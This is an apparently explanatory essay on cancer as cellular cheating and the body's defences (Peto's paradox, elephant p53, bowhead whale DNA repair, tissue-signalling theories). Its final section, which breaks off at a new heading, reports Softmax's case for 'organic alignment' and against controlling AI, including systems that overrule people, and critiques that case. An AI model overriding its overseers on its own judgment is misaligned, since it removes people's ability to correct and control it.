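The body therefore uses regulatory T cells to stop other immune cells from attacking it (Karolinska Institutet, 2025). Mary Brunkow, Fred Ramsdell and Shimon Sakaguchi won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for their work on these cells. Children born without working regulatory T cells usually develop severe autoimmune disease early in life. Regulatory T cells can also protect tumours by suppressing T cells that would otherwise attack them.

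Thomas and colleagues list further drawbacks. Constant surveillance uses energy, and much of that energy may go into killing cells that would never have become dangerous. Strong immune responses could also interfere with wound healing or stop an embryo from implanting in the womb. Inflammation can also help a tumour, because macrophages, immune cells that clear away debris and help repair wounds, support the growth of new blood vessels and dampen T cell attacks.

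### Would a weaker attack last longer?

Thomas and colleagues suggest another reason for restraint, based on a cancer treatment called adaptive therapy. High doses of a drug kill the sensitive tumour cells and leave the resistant ones without competitors. In adaptive therapy, doctors instead pause treatment while many sensitive cells are still alive. If resistance slows a cell's growth without the drug, the sensitive cells then outgrow the resistant ones. In a trial on advanced prostate cancer, adaptive therapy delayed tumour growth compared with standard treatment.

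Suppose a tumour has a million cells and 1 per cent of them are resistant to treatment. Killing 99 per cent of the sensitive cells leaves 9,900 of them and 10,000 resistant ones, so about half the remaining tumour is resistant. Killing half the sensitive cells leaves 495,000 of them, so about 2 per cent of the remaining tumour is resistant.

Thomas and colleagues propose that natural selection may have favoured immune systems that contain some tumours instead of trying to destroy them. They call this natural adaptive therapy. If they are right, drugs that push the immune system to kill as many tumour cells as possible could sometimes speed up the evolution of resistance.

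This is still a hypothesis. It depends on selection for less recognisable tumours, which is well supported, but there is little evidence that hiding from immune cells slows a tumour cell's growth. It is also unclear whether immune restraint evolved for this purpose. Avoiding autoimmunity is reason enough for a body to limit its immune responses, and tumours themselves suppress immune cells.

Restraint would also be a poor strategy against very small tumours. If one tumour cell in a million is resistant, a tumour of 1,000 cells probably contains none, and killing every cell would end the threat. A tumour of a billion cells would contain about 1,000 resistant ones, and only then could it be better to leave some non-resistant cells alive to compete with them.

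## Body size, lifespan and the amount of protection a body needs

Mice and whales both grow from a single cell, so their cells start with equally strong shared interests. But building and maintaining a whale takes far more cell divisions, and any of them can produce a cheating cell. Without better protection, whales should get much more cancer than mice.

In the 1970s, the British epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed that large animals don't seem to get this extra cancer. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet the two species don't differ enormously in cancer risk (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, 2017, *Peto's Paradox*). Biologists call the gap between expected and observed amounts of cancer Peto's paradox.

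Within a species, larger individuals have a higher risk of cancer. Taller people get more cancer, and *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* notes that among dog breeds, cancer is the only cause of death studied that becomes more common with body weight. Breeders created large dogs so recently that natural selection has had little time to adjust their defences. If large species escape most of the extra risk, they probably evolved other changes along with their size.

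### How one more mutation can offset a larger body

Suppose first that a single event can turn a cell malignant, with probability *p*. The chance that a body of *C* cells gets cancer is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*C*

Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, illustrates this with a *p* of one in a million. The risk of cancer is then about 1 per cent for an animal of 10,000 cells, 63 per cent for one of a million, and 95 per cent for one of three million. A mouse has billions of cells, so at that rate every mouse would get cancer.

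In the multistage model, a cancer needs several mutations in the same cell lineage. Suppose each mutation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a given lineage during the animal's life. If a cancer needs *k* mutations and the body has *N* lineages, the expected number of cancers is *N*/1,000^*k*.

| Cell lineages | Mutations needed | Expected cancers per lifetime | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
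| 10 million | 3 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 billion | 3 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 10 billion | 4 | 0.01 | 1% |

A body can therefore offset a thousandfold increase in lineages by evolving one more check that a mutant needs another mutation to disable.

A longer life is harder to offset, because it gives every mutation more time to occur. If an animal lives ten times as long, each mutation becomes about ten times as likely, and a cancer that needs four becomes 10,000 times as likely. Peto's own approximation, which Lynch (2025) explains in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, makes risk proportional to body size times the sixth power of lifespan. By this formula, a human should have about 730 billion times a mouse's risk. Lynch also compares elephants with rock hyraxes, their small relatives. Elephants are about 1,300 times as heavy and live about three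 times as long, so they should have about 1.4 million times the risk, but about 4.5 per cent of each species get cancer. (Lynch's own figure is about 13 million, because of a slip in dividing the weights.)

The calculation in the table assumes that mutations are independent, but one mutation often makes the next more likely. If the first of four mutations damages DNA repair and makes each of the other three ten times as likely, the large animal in the table would develop an average of 10 cancers instead of 0.01, the same as if it had only three independent checks. A first mutation that helps a cell's descendants spread through the tissue has a similar effect, because more cells can then acquire the second. An extra check therefore adds its full protection only if the loss of another check doesn't make the extra one more likely to fail.

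The expected risk in the paradox also depends on the assumption that a cell is equally likely to become cancerous in every species, according to *Can Peto's paradox be used as the null hypothesis*. Cells in large animals tend to have a slower metabolism, and *Trans-Scale Insights into Variability in Radiation Cancer Risk* suggests that they may therefore suffer less DNA damage. Large size might therefore provide some protection against cancer.

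Measured mutation rates explain a good part of the paradox. *From mice to humans* describes a study of intestinal crypts from 16 mammal species, in which long-lived species gained far fewer mutations per year, so different species ended their lives with similar totals. According to *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*, the mutation burden varied only threefold across mammals whose body mass varied 40,000-fold. If the same holds in other tissues, living longer hardly raises the lifetime chance of each mutation, which leaves mainly the effect of having more cells. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice, a difference that one more required mutation would offset in the example above.

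### Do larger species get more cancer?

Most of the evidence comes from zoos, where vets examine many of the animals that die. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) used records of 110,148 adult mammals, including post-mortem findings for 11,840, and counted cancers that had contributed to an animal's death. *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (Compton, Harris and colleagues, 2023) used 16,049 post-mortems of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians, and counted cancers whether or not they caused death. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed records from the Compton study with a different statistical method. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed seven datasets, including those from the first two studies.

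| Study | Species | Result for body mass |
|---|---|---|
| Vincze and colleagues | 191 mammals | Cancer deaths fall from 3.8% at 1 kg to 2.9% at 1,024 kg, which could be chance |
| Compton and colleagues | 292 land vertebrates | Cancers rise by about 0.7 percentage points per tenfold increase in mass, but clearly only after allowing for length of gestation |
| Butler and colleagues | 263 land vertebrates | In birds and mammals, cancers become about 34% more common per tenfold increase in mass |
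| Dujon and colleagues | Seven overlapping datasets | In mammals, cancers rise slightly with mass but cancer deaths fall slightly |

The final version of the larger survey, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), likewise found a link between body mass and cancer only after allowing for gestation. The prevalence of all tumours, including benign ones, rose more clearly with mass, by 2.1 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

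Butler and colleagues conclude that Peto's paradox is false. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) reply in *Paradoxical indeed* that Peto claimed only that size made far less difference than one would expect, not that it made none. The size of the effect supports them. As Simons points out, cancer in Butler's data rises from about 2.5 to 7 per cent while body mass rises about 3,000-fold. If risk were proportional to the number of cells, practically every animal at the upper end would get cancer. The dispute is partly about what to call a paradox, since both sides agree that large animals get less cancer than their size alone would predict.

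They disagree more seriously about how the protection evolved. Butler and colleagues found less cancer than expected in bird and mammal lineages whose body size had changed quickly. They estimate that the Asian elephant's history of rapid size change reduces its expected cancers by 56 per cent, to the level of an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger. Critics object that the measure treats growing and shrinking lineages alike. A small animal with large ancestors may have inherited strong defences, while a lineage that has just grown large may not have had time to evolve them.

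Compton, Boddy and colleagues also call Butler's model deeply flawed in *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology* (2026). They say it adds a fixed number of cancers for a given body size, however many animals the vets examined. This seems to be a misreading, because models of this kind normally use logarithms, so body size multiplies the expected number of cancers. But when they analysed the data with their own method, the link between cancer and change in body size disappeared, so it is too early to rely on that link.

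Dujon and colleagues consider the question unresolved, mainly because vets have examined so few animals of most species. If a tenth of a species gets cancer, 25 post-mortems will find no cases about 7 per cent of the time. When the group redistributed the numbers of post-mortems among species, cancers in mammals rose significantly with body mass in 42 of 50 trials. Deaths from cancer may show the opposite trend because a tumour has to grow larger to kill a large animal, or because zoos take better care of elephants than of mice.

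Other differences between species matter far more than size. In Vincze and colleagues' data, body mass accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in cancer deaths. Mammals that often eat other mammals have the highest risk, perhaps partly because they catch cancer-causing viruses from their prey. Vets found no cancer in 196 blackbuck, a kind of antelope, but cancer contributed to 57 per cent of deaths in the kowari, a small marsupial. *Germline mutation rate predicts cancer mortality across 37 vertebrate species* reports that a species' germline mutation rate accounts for 13 per cent of the variation in cancer deaths.

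### Extra copies of p53 in elephants

Elephants have about 20 extra copies of *TP53*, the gene for p53. These are retrogenes, which arise when a cell copies a gene's RNA back into DNA and inserts it somewhere else in the genome. In *TP53 copy number expansion*, researchers exposed skin cells from elephants, hyraxes, aardvarks and armadillos to ultraviolet light and drugs that damage DNA. The elephant cells generally switched on p53 signalling at lower doses than the others. *How elephants beat cancer* reports that the retrogenes were necessary for elephant cells to die more readily after DNA damage, and that adding them to mouse cells made those cells more sensitive to the damage too.

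*Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* describes a comparison that fits this result. After DNA damage, more cells died in elephant samples than in samples from healthy people, and fewest died in samples from people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, who have only one working copy of *TP53*. Elephants and humans differ in many other ways, but the experiment with mouse cells makes it likely that the extra copies contribute to the difference.

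It is less clear how the extra copies do so. According to *Beyond the Lab*, their proteins may stop MDM2 from marking ordinary p53 for destruction. If so, the 20 extra copies would give elephants a more sensitive check by making ordinary p53 more effective. They could not replace ordinary p53, so a cell that lost the ordinary gene would lose much of their benefit.

Elephants are not immune to cancer either. A survey of 35 African elephants found no malignant tumours, but a sample that small is compatible with a rate of up to about 8 per cent. About 41 per cent of Asian elephants have tumours of some kind, and Compton, Vincze and colleagues cite estimates of 0.4 to 14.6 per cent for malignant tumours. Both species have the extra copies. Butler and colleagues found that Asian elephants get less cancer than expected, but that their rate is not exceptionally low.

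### Better DNA repair in bowhead whales

Bowhead whales can weigh over 80,000 kilograms and live for more than 200 years. Unlike elephants, they have no extra copies of *TP53*. *Evidence for improved DNA repair in the long-lived bowhead whale* (2025) reports experiments that introduced cancer-promoting changes into fibroblasts, which are cells from connective tissue. Whale fibroblasts needed fewer mutations than human ones to become cancerous. The researchers had expected them to need more because the whales live so long.

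Their other results, which Paniagua and Joyce (2026) discuss in *Insights into a long life without cancer*, suggest that whales instead prevent mutations. Whale tumours had fewer mutations than human or mouse tumours, and whale cells repaired breaks through both strands of DNA more efficiently and accurately than cells from other mammals. The whale cells also contained unusually large amounts of CIRBP, a protein that cells make more of in the cold. When the researchers put the whale's version of the CIRBP gene into human cells, the rate of DNA repair doubled, according to The New York Times (2025). Fruit flies with the gene lived longer and resisted radiation better.

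In the multistage model, a lower mutation rate can compensate for fewer checks. A cancer that needs three mutations, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000, is as rare as one that needs four, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. But Nature Asia notes an important limitation in the experiments, which used fibroblasts, while most cancers begin in epithelial cells. Whale epithelium might have additional checks that nobody has tested.

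Longer-lived species seem to have better DNA repair in other animals too. *Molecular evolution of animal aging* describes a comparison of 20 rodent species with maximum lifespans from three to over 40 years, in which the longer-lived species repaired double-strand breaks more efficiently. Repair of the kind of damage sunlight causes was not related to lifespan, but was better in species active by day. Selection therefore seems to adjust different kinds of repair to different needs.

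### Naked mole-rats and other small animals

The naked mole-rat, a burrowing African rodent, is about as small as a mouse but can live for more than 30 years, so it needs protection against cancer because of its lifespan rather than its size. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms. Its cells stop dividing unusually early when they touch each other, and they respond very strongly to signals from *CDKN2A*, a tumour suppressor gene that halts division. Its tissues also contain protective hyaluronic acid, a long sugar molecule that fills the space between cells.

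For decades, no one had reported a cancer in a naked mole-rat, and some accounts called the species immune. In 2016, veterinary pathologists described the first cases, in captive animals. Cancer still seems to be rare in the species. Among the birds and mammals that Butler and colleagues examined, the naked mole-rat's number of cancers fell furthest below what their model predicted. It is hard to say how much each proposed mechanism contributes, because one that stops cells from dividing in a dish may do much less in a living animal.

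Bats also live long for their size, but Simons reports that their cells have only limited internal barriers to excessive division. Dujon and colleagues point to bats' strong immune systems as a possible explanation. A long-lived species may therefore not need especially strict checks inside its cells if it has other kinds of protection.

### Did these traits evolve to prevent cancer?

Elephants' extra p53 genes protect them from cancer, but the genes may not have spread for that reason. Compton, Ågren and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Elephant and the Spandrel* that selection may have favoured general upkeep of the body, with cancer resistance as a by-product. Evolutionary biologists call such by-products spandrels, after the spaces left over between side-by-side arches.

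Compton and colleagues suggest that a species would still need its mechanisms for suppressing cancer even if cancer posed no threat, because the genes involved have many other functions. p53 takes part in the development of mice and zebrafish, in wound healing in flatworms, and in the death of stressed germ cells in flies and roundworms. Plants have relatives of the tumour suppressor genes *RB1* and *BRCA1*, although tumours harm plants much less than they harm animals. These genes became known as cancer genes partly because cancer researchers discovered them.

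They also point out that a large body needs more cell divisions before birth. Extra mutations could disrupt an elephant's development long before they caused a tumour, and selection is strongest early in life. Better control of mutations would then evolve because it produced healthy calves, and adult elephants would get less cancer as a result.

This is a strong objection to treating every gene that prevents cancer as an adaptation against cancer, but it is weaker as an explanation of the elephant's extra copies. Ancient functions of p53 explain why elephants have the gene, but not why they have 20 more copies of it than their relatives. The copies could have spread by chance, as *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9* acknowledges, or because they improved development, or because they prevented tumours. Compton and colleagues make a general argument and do not trace the copies' history, so all three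 remain possible.

The bowhead whale is a better example for their case, because accurate DNA repair benefits every tissue, and Paniagua and Joyce suggest that the whale's high levels of CIRBP may be an adaptation to icy water. Large rodents fit the case less well, because Dujon and colleagues note that rodent species over 10 kilograms switch off telomerase in their body cells, which limits how often those cells can divide. This limit makes tissue harder to renew, so it is much more likely to have evolved to stop runaway cell lineages than for general upkeep.

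The objection also affects whether these traits count as enforcement. Arvid Ågren, who co-wrote the objection, also co-wrote the review that defines enforcement as something that evolved at least partly to reduce selfish behaviour. If the elephant's extra copies spread only because they improved development, they would be by-product enforcement. But "at least partly" is an easy condition to meet. Compton and colleagues count immune surveillance and the death of damaged cells as "upkeep of the body", so selection for upkeep is partly selection against cells that multiply at the body's expense, even if few of those cells would ever have formed a fatal tumour.

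### Does enforcement grow with the body?

Larger bodies should evolve stricter enforcement even when it does some harm. In Ågren and colleagues' model of cell suicide, a trait that kills would-be cancer cells can do more harm and still spread when bodies have more cells. The limit on telomerase in large rodents fits this prediction well. Elephant cells die more readily, which also fits if the elephant's extra gene copies spread at least partly because they removed dangerous cells.

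The whale's better repair protects it in a different way, by reducing the number of cells that acquire growth mutations. Such a mutation gives a cell its own interests at that gene, so repair preserves the shared interests the body started with instead of restraining cells that no longer share them. Comparisons between species are good evidence that protection per cell increases with body size, but the increase can come from stricter enforcement, fewer mutations or both.

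Cancer rates alone can't separate these contributions. Researchers would have to measure, in the same tissues of many species, how often mutant cells arise and how many of them the body stops. The 16-species comparison of intestinal crypts provides some early data on mutation rates, but biologists have no comparable survey of how often elephants, whales and mice remove mutant cells.

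## Whether cancer is cheating or a loss of communication

Counting the mutant cells that a body stops makes sense only if those cells would otherwise multiply and harm the body. Some biologists disagree with this view of cancer and think that cells divide, rest and specialise in response to signals from the surrounding tissue, and that a tumour forms when those signals fail. About 60 years ago, the cancer specialist David Smithers compared a tumour to a traffic jam, which nobody could explain by studying car engines. *Cancer research and the mainstream of biology* cites the comparison approvingly.

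The two views predict different behaviour from a tumour cell placed in healthy surroundings. A cell that cheats because of inherited changes should keep cheating, while one that only lacks the right signals should behave normally again.

### Tumour cells in mouse embryos

Teratocarcinomas are tumours that usually arise from germ cells and contain a jumble of tissues. Embryonal carcinoma cells, which have not yet specialised, keep them growing. *The origins of human pluripotent stem cells* (Andrews, 2024) describes a 1964 experiment in which a single cell from a teratocarcinoma, probably an embryonal carcinoma cell, produced a new tumour in another mouse.

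In 1975, Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee took embryonal carcinoma cells from a tumour that researchers had passed from mouse to mouse for eight years. They injected the cells into very early mouse embryos. Some of the embryos grew into healthy mice in which descendants of the tumour cells formed part of many normal tissues and produced working sperm. Ralph Brinster had already obtained a similar result, and another group soon confirmed it.

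This is striking evidence that signals can turn a malignant cell into a normal one, but it may not apply to most cancers. Embryonal carcinoma cells closely resemble normal cells in the early embryo, so they can respond to its signals. Andrews also notes that the mouse cells typically have a normal number of chromosomes, while human ones usually have about three sets, with many rearrangements. Mintz and Illmensee concluded that their cells had no cancer-causing mutations. If they were right, the experiment shows that a tumour can arise without such mutations, but not that healthy surroundings can make cells with those mutations normal again.

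### A tumour virus in chick embryos

Rous sarcoma virus carries an overactive growth gene, *src*, and causes tumours in chickens. In 1984, David Dolberg and Mina Bissell injected the virus into chick embryos. It infected the embryos' cells but caused no tumours. When the experimenters moved infected cells to a dish, the cells began to grow like cancer.

Bissell's group later used a modified virus that also turned infected cells blue. Weaver, Petersen and colleagues report in *Reversion of the Malignant Phenotype of Human Breast Cells in Three-Dimensional Culture* (1997) that the blue cells formed part of apparently normal feathers and other tissues, but quickly became cancerous when grown in a dish. These experiments go further than the one with mouse embryos because the cells behaved normally despite having a known cancer gene.

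The protection weakens after hatching. Dolberg, Hollingsworth and colleagues found in *Wounding and its role in RSV-mediated tumor formation* (1985) that tumours in chickens stayed at the injection site even when the virus was in the blood. But a tumour could also form at a wound elsewhere on the body. The cancer gene therefore seems to need surroundings that permit growth, such as a healing wound.

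The cheating view can explain this too. Ducasse, Arnal and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer*, argue that cheats of all kinds spread when a disturbance weakens the usual controls or frees up resources. It is also uncertain how far findings from a single viral gene in an embryo apply to adult tumours, which usually have several cancer-promoting mutations and have often evolved for decades.

### Breast cancer cells in a gel

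Weaver and colleagues grew two lines of breast cells, both from the same woman, in a gel resembling the thin layer of protein beneath the lining of a milk gland. One line was non-malignant, and the other had become malignant during long culture and had a p53 mutation and extra copies of the growth gene *MYC*. The non-malignant cells formed neat balls of six to eight cells and stopped dividing, while the malignant ones formed irregular clumps of about 20 cells and kept growing.

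The group then added an antibody that blocks β1-integrin, a receptor through which cells respond to the material around them. More than 95 per cent of the malignant colonies formed neat balls and stopped growing. The cells still had their mutations and formed irregular clumps again when the group regrew them without the antibody.

The group also exposed malignant cells to the antibody for three hours and then injected them into mice with weakened immunity. Tumours grew in 7 of these 16 mice, compared with 15 of 16 that received untreated cells and 14 of 16 that received cells treated with an inactive antibody.

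Weaver and colleagues conclude that the structure of a tissue can override the genes of its cells. That is true of the treated colonies, but normal surroundings alone did not restore the malignant cells, which had formed clumps in the same gel where the non-malignant cells formed neat balls. The malignant cells also needed an antibody that compensated for a fault in their signalling, and this antibody killed more than 70 per cent of the non-malignant cells.

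The reverse experiment supports the communication view better. When the group interfered with a different integrin on the non-malignant cells, they formed large, disorganised clumps. Faulty signalling was therefore enough to make cells grow like a tumour in a dish, without a new mutation.

Experiments with other breast cancer cells had more limited success. In *Matrix stiffness-induced IKBKE and MAPK8 signaling drives a phenotypic switch*, malignant cells mostly stayed in place on a gel as soft as normal breast tissue but invaded one as stiff as a tumour. In *'Normalizing' the malignant phenotype of luminal breast cancer cells via alpha(v)beta(3)-integrin*, cells given a different integrin formed nearly normal structures in culture. They still formed tumours in mice, although the tumour cells were more specialised than usual.

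*Tumor reversion* (Tripathi, Kashyap and colleagues, 2021) lists similar experiments on leukaemia and on cancers of the prostate, colon and other organs. Most of the experiments used cell lines or mice, and many changed a protein inside the cells instead of the surrounding tissue. The paper also lists mutations that restore the *BRCA1* gene in ovarian cancers, but these make the tumour resistant to treatment, so they are hardly a return to normal behaviour.

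Acute promyelocytic leukaemia is the best example in patients. A form of vitamin A makes the leukaemia cells mature, and combining it with arsenic cures most patients. Both drugs act on an abnormal protein caused by a chromosome rearrangement. The treatment shows that some cancer cells can still respond to a signal to specialise, but also that a mutation had stopped them from responding.

### Tissue organisation field theory

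The biologists Carlos Sonnenschein and Ana Soto have developed tissue organisation field theory, the most detailed alternative to the idea that mutations cause cancer. Their 2020 paper, *Over a century of cancer research*, contrasts it with that idea, which they call somatic mutation theory.

| Question | Somatic mutation theory, as they describe it | Tissue organisation field theory |
|---|---|---|
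| What do cells do if nothing stimulates or restrains them? | Rest | Divide and move |
| Where does cancer begin? | In one mutated cell | In the interactions between the cell types of a tissue |
| What role do mutations play? | They cause the cancer | They are a side effect |
| Can a cancer cell become normal again? | No | Yes, if the tissue restrains it again |

Sonnenschein and Soto's most direct evidence comes from an experiment on rat mammary glands. They exposed either the epithelium, from which breast cancers arise, or the surrounding connective tissue to a cancer-causing chemical, and then recombined the two. Unexposed epithelium could become cancerous when combined with exposed connective tissue. They also point out that inert implants can cause tumours without directly damaging DNA, and that neuroblastomas, a type of childhood tumour, sometimes mature into harmless tissue.

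The rat experiment is good evidence that a carcinogen can act through the surrounding tissue, but it doesn't show that mutations in the epithelium were irrelevant. Damaged connective tissue might cause new mutations in the epithelium or help existing mutants spread. Sonnenschein and Soto reject such combined explanations as versions of somatic mutation theory, because mutations would still be a cause. This objection is about how to classify the explanations and doesn't provide evidence against them.

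They also argue that mutations are neither necessary nor sufficient for cancer, since many normal cells have cancer-linked mutations and researchers have found none in some tumours. But a cause can be neither necessary nor sufficient, as smoking is for lung cancer. Tumours without known mutations may also have heritable changes that researchers missed.

Inherited cancers are a bigger problem for the theory. Sonnenschein and Soto accept that inherited mutations can lead to cancer, and suggest that they do so by affecting every cell in a tissue. This explanation already gives mutations a causal role, and it doesn't account for why people born with one faulty copy of *TP53* often get tumours whose cells have lost the working copy, while the surrounding tissue still has it.

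The response of one leukaemia to treatment is further evidence that mutations matter. The drug imatinib blocks an abnormal protein that drives chronic myeloid leukaemia. When the disease becomes resistant, the leukaemia cells often have a new mutation that stops the drug from binding to that protein. Both the drug's success and this kind of resistance would be very surprising if mutations were only a by-product of the disease.

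The theory's claim that cells divide by default is more plausible, because single-celled organisms generally divide when they have enough food. It also fits the cheating view well, because a mutation can then produce a cheat simply by making a body cell unresponsive to whatever restrains it from dividing.

*Characterizing causality in cancer* describes a version of the theory in which damaged tissue structure leads to mutations, and the growing tumour then damages the tissue further. Sonnenschein and Soto object that their theory has never given mutations a causal role. The version they reject is more convincing because it explains both the rat experiment and the response to imatinib.

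### Levin's bioelectric account

The developmental biologist Michael Levin also explains cancer as a breakdown in communication, but emphasises electrical signals. Every living cell maintains a voltage across its membrane, and many neighbouring cells exchange ions through channels called gap junctions. Levin argues that the resulting pattern of voltages helps guide the shape of organs. *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (Moreddu and Levin, 2025) attributes cancer to cells disconnecting from this network.

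*From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026) describes the change in terms of goals, where a goal is a state that a system acts to maintain, as a thermostat maintains a temperature. A single cell regulates things such as its own acidity and energy supply, while a group of connected cells can regulate the shape of an organ. A disconnected cell goes back to regulating only its own state and treats the rest of the body as its environment.

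Experiments on tadpoles provide some support. In 2013, Brook Chernet and Levin put human cancer genes into frog embryos, which then developed tumour-like growths whose cells had abnormal voltages. When they added ion channels that made the voltages more normal, fewer growths formed. In related experiments, changing the voltage of certain cells made pigment cells multiply and invade other tissues, even without an added cancer gene.

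These results suggest that voltage can affect whether cells behave like a tumour. They are weaker evidence that cancer is fundamentally a loss of contact with an electrical network. Voltage directly affects cell division and movement, so changing it could suppress a growth without restoring any information about an organ's shape. The growths also appeared within days, while many human cancers take decades.

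Another difficulty is that tumour cells, as Moreddu and Levin point out, change the behaviour of nearby healthy cells and attract new blood vessels, which requires a good deal of communication. Moreddu and Levin doubt that these abilities are specific adaptations, because they see no selection in favour of "the cleverness of cancer". Yet they also say that mutation and selection among tumour cells help cancers adapt to treatment. Such selection could also favour cells that can manipulate their neighbours.

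### Do tumours adapt, or do controls only break down?

Philosophers of biology disagree about how much natural selection explains in a tumour. In *Cancer cells and adaptive explanations* (2012), Pierre-Luc Germain accepts that cancer cells meet the minimum conditions for natural selection, but argues that they are not a typical evolving population and that their most impressive abilities did not build up gradually through selection in the tumour. Healthy cells already have the genes for those abilities. Embryonic cells migrate, for example, and wounded tissue grows new blood vessels. A tumour cell only has to switch those genes on at the wrong time.

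Christopher Lean and Anya Plutynski replied in *The evolution of failure* (2016) that tumours do rely on abilities that evolved because they benefited whole organisms, but that selection also operates among a tumour's cells. The two explanations answer different questions. The evolution of animals explains why a human cell can migrate at all, while selection in the tumour explains why cells that migrate at the wrong time became common.

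The philosopher Samir Okasha's *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006) distinguishes between measuring a group's success by the number of individuals it produces and by the number of new groups it produces. A tumour increases a body's success only by the first measure, because the body produces more cells without producing more bodies.

A cell is a cheat only if it gains descendants at the body's expense, so having many descendants isn't enough. In a healthy person, blood-forming cells leave far more descendants than nerve cells do, and daughter cells inherit the difference between the two types. Blood-forming cells still aren't cheats, because the body benefits from their work.

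This definition does not require a tumour to evolve a new ability. Even if Germain is right that tumours mostly reuse old programmes, a cell that multiplies by switching one on can still be a cheat.

### What a traffic jam leaves out

Many tumour cells still behave abnormally after they move to a new place. Researchers can transplant tumours from one mouse to another, and the cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils have spread through many healthy animals. The new hosts' tissues had normal structure and signals, but the cancer cells still grew, so whatever made them grow must have been something they passed on to their daughter cells.

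Mutations are the best-supported explanation in most cancers, because the same genes are mutated repeatedly in unrelated patients. This could also happen if those genes mutate easily, so researchers compare mutations that change a protein with silent ones that don't. If chance would produce three protein-changing mutations in a gene for every silent one, a large set of tumours with 100 silent mutations in that gene should have about 300 protein-changing ones. If there are 900, selection has probably favoured about 600 of them.

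*Universal patterns of selection in cancer and somatic tissues* (2017) applied this method to 7,664 tumours. The average tumour had about four single-letter changes in protein-coding DNA that had helped its cells spread. Bowel cancers averaged more than ten, and testicular cancers fewer than one. Testicular cancers usually arise from germ cells, as teratocarcinomas do, so Mintz and Illmensee may have picked a kind of cancer that depends unusually little on such mutations.

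Selection can favour similar changes outside the body. Andrews reports that cultures of human embryonic stem cells repeatedly gain extra copies of the same parts of chromosomes. One of these parts contains *BCL2L1*, a gene that protects cells from programmed cell death. Mutations in *TP53* also spread in the cultures. These results show that a cell lineage can displace others because of changes it inherited. They don't show how tumours begin, because a dish lacks the normal signals of a tissue.

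The spread of a mutant lineage doesn't prove that it is cheating, since some of the clones in the normal oesophagus seem to do little harm. In cancer, the spreading lineage also damages the body. The experiments that restored cancer cells to normal behaviour show that this damage often depends on the cells' surroundings, but they don't show that inherited differences between cells are unimportant.

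### Is signalling a third source of order?

Cells that share interests still have to coordinate. Two cells in an embryo may benefit equally if one becomes liver and the other becomes skin, but they need signals to determine which becomes which. If a signal goes wrong, a baby can be born with an extra finger. This can happen without any cell lineage gaining an advantage over the others, so coordination can fail without cheating.

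Building a body therefore requires signalling as well as shared interests, but signalling does not separately explain why cheats fail to take over, because a signal can restrain a cell only if the cell responds to it. Cells with the same genes have no genetic reason to evolve to ignore each other's signals, and bodies whose cells respond properly leave more offspring. Shared interests explain why such signalling evolves and why it can be reliable.

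A mutation can stop a cell responding to a signal that limits division. If the cell then multiplies at the body's expense, it has become a cheat through a loss of communication, so both descriptions of cancer apply. Other cells can still use signals to stop it, as immune cells do through death receptors. These signals are part of enforcement, and they work only if the mutant still has the receptor and the machinery that responds to it.

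## Arguments from bodies to AI safety

A body relies on cells that mostly share its interests and on checks that stop the ones that don't. People who work on AI alignment, the fit between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, have borrowed both ideas. Some hope that AI systems can come to share people's goals as cells share a body's, while others want to copy the immune system. A few biologists have asked whether people and AI could merge into something like a body.

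### Organic alignment

The San Francisco start-up Softmax makes the most ambitious comparison. One of its founders is Emmett Shear, who also founded the video-streaming service Twitch and was once interim chief executive of the AI company OpenAI. Softmax's *Align to flourish*, a mission statement from April 2025, gives an argument for what the company calls organic alignment:

1. Individuals are aligned if they share fundamental goals.
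2. Cells became aligned by taking on different roles while sharing a deeper goal, the flourishing of the organism.
3. Animals in packs and people in families, teams and societies become aligned in the same way.
4. AI agents can therefore learn to align with each other, and eventually with people, by becoming parts of a larger whole.

A second argument is against "hierarchical" alignment, in which an AI system follows rules or obeys a person. Softmax argues that this works until the rules or the person are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter, so control works best when AI is weak and control is least needed. In *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025), an interview published by the venture capital firm a16z, Shear also rejects controlling and steering AI altogether. He wants systems that care about people and can refuse harmful requests.

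The first argument leaves out why cells share a goal. Softmax describes cells as learning to come together and specialise, but most of this "learning" was natural selection acting on bodies whose cells began as clones. The cells therefore had shared interests before they had separate roles. AI agents that take on different roles in a group don't automatically have such shared interests.

The argument against control has a different gap, because a smarter AI may know better than its supervisor how to reach a goal without having a good goal. The freedom to overrule people could prevent mistakes if the AI pursues what they want, but it makes the AI more dangerous if it pursues something else. Giving up control is therefore safe only if organic alignment has already succeeded.

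Softmax's contrast between shared goals and hierarchy also leaves out much of a body's enforcement, which is neither. No central supervisor controls when p53 stops a damaged cell or chooses which tumour cell each T cell kills.

To study organic alignment, Softmax trains groups of AI agents in simple game-like worlds. The idea is that agents that learn to align in small groups will form larger agents, which will then learn to align with each other, and so on until they can align with people. In one game, *Cogs vs Clips*, Softmax gives each team a collective score. If that score is an agent's only reward, the agent has nothing to gain by harming its team, just as a cell in a clone has nothing to gain by replacing the germline. But the designers created this shared interest when they chose the score, and it doesn't extend to anyone whose welfare the score leaves out.

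According to the *cogames* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, a platform called Coworld has since replaced the game's package. People and their coding agents play in ranked leagues on Coworld, and Softmax expects the agents' skills in cooperation and negotiation to carry over into the real world. They may, but an agent that is good at predicting and persuading others can use those skills to cheat as well as to cooperate.

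### Shear's immune system

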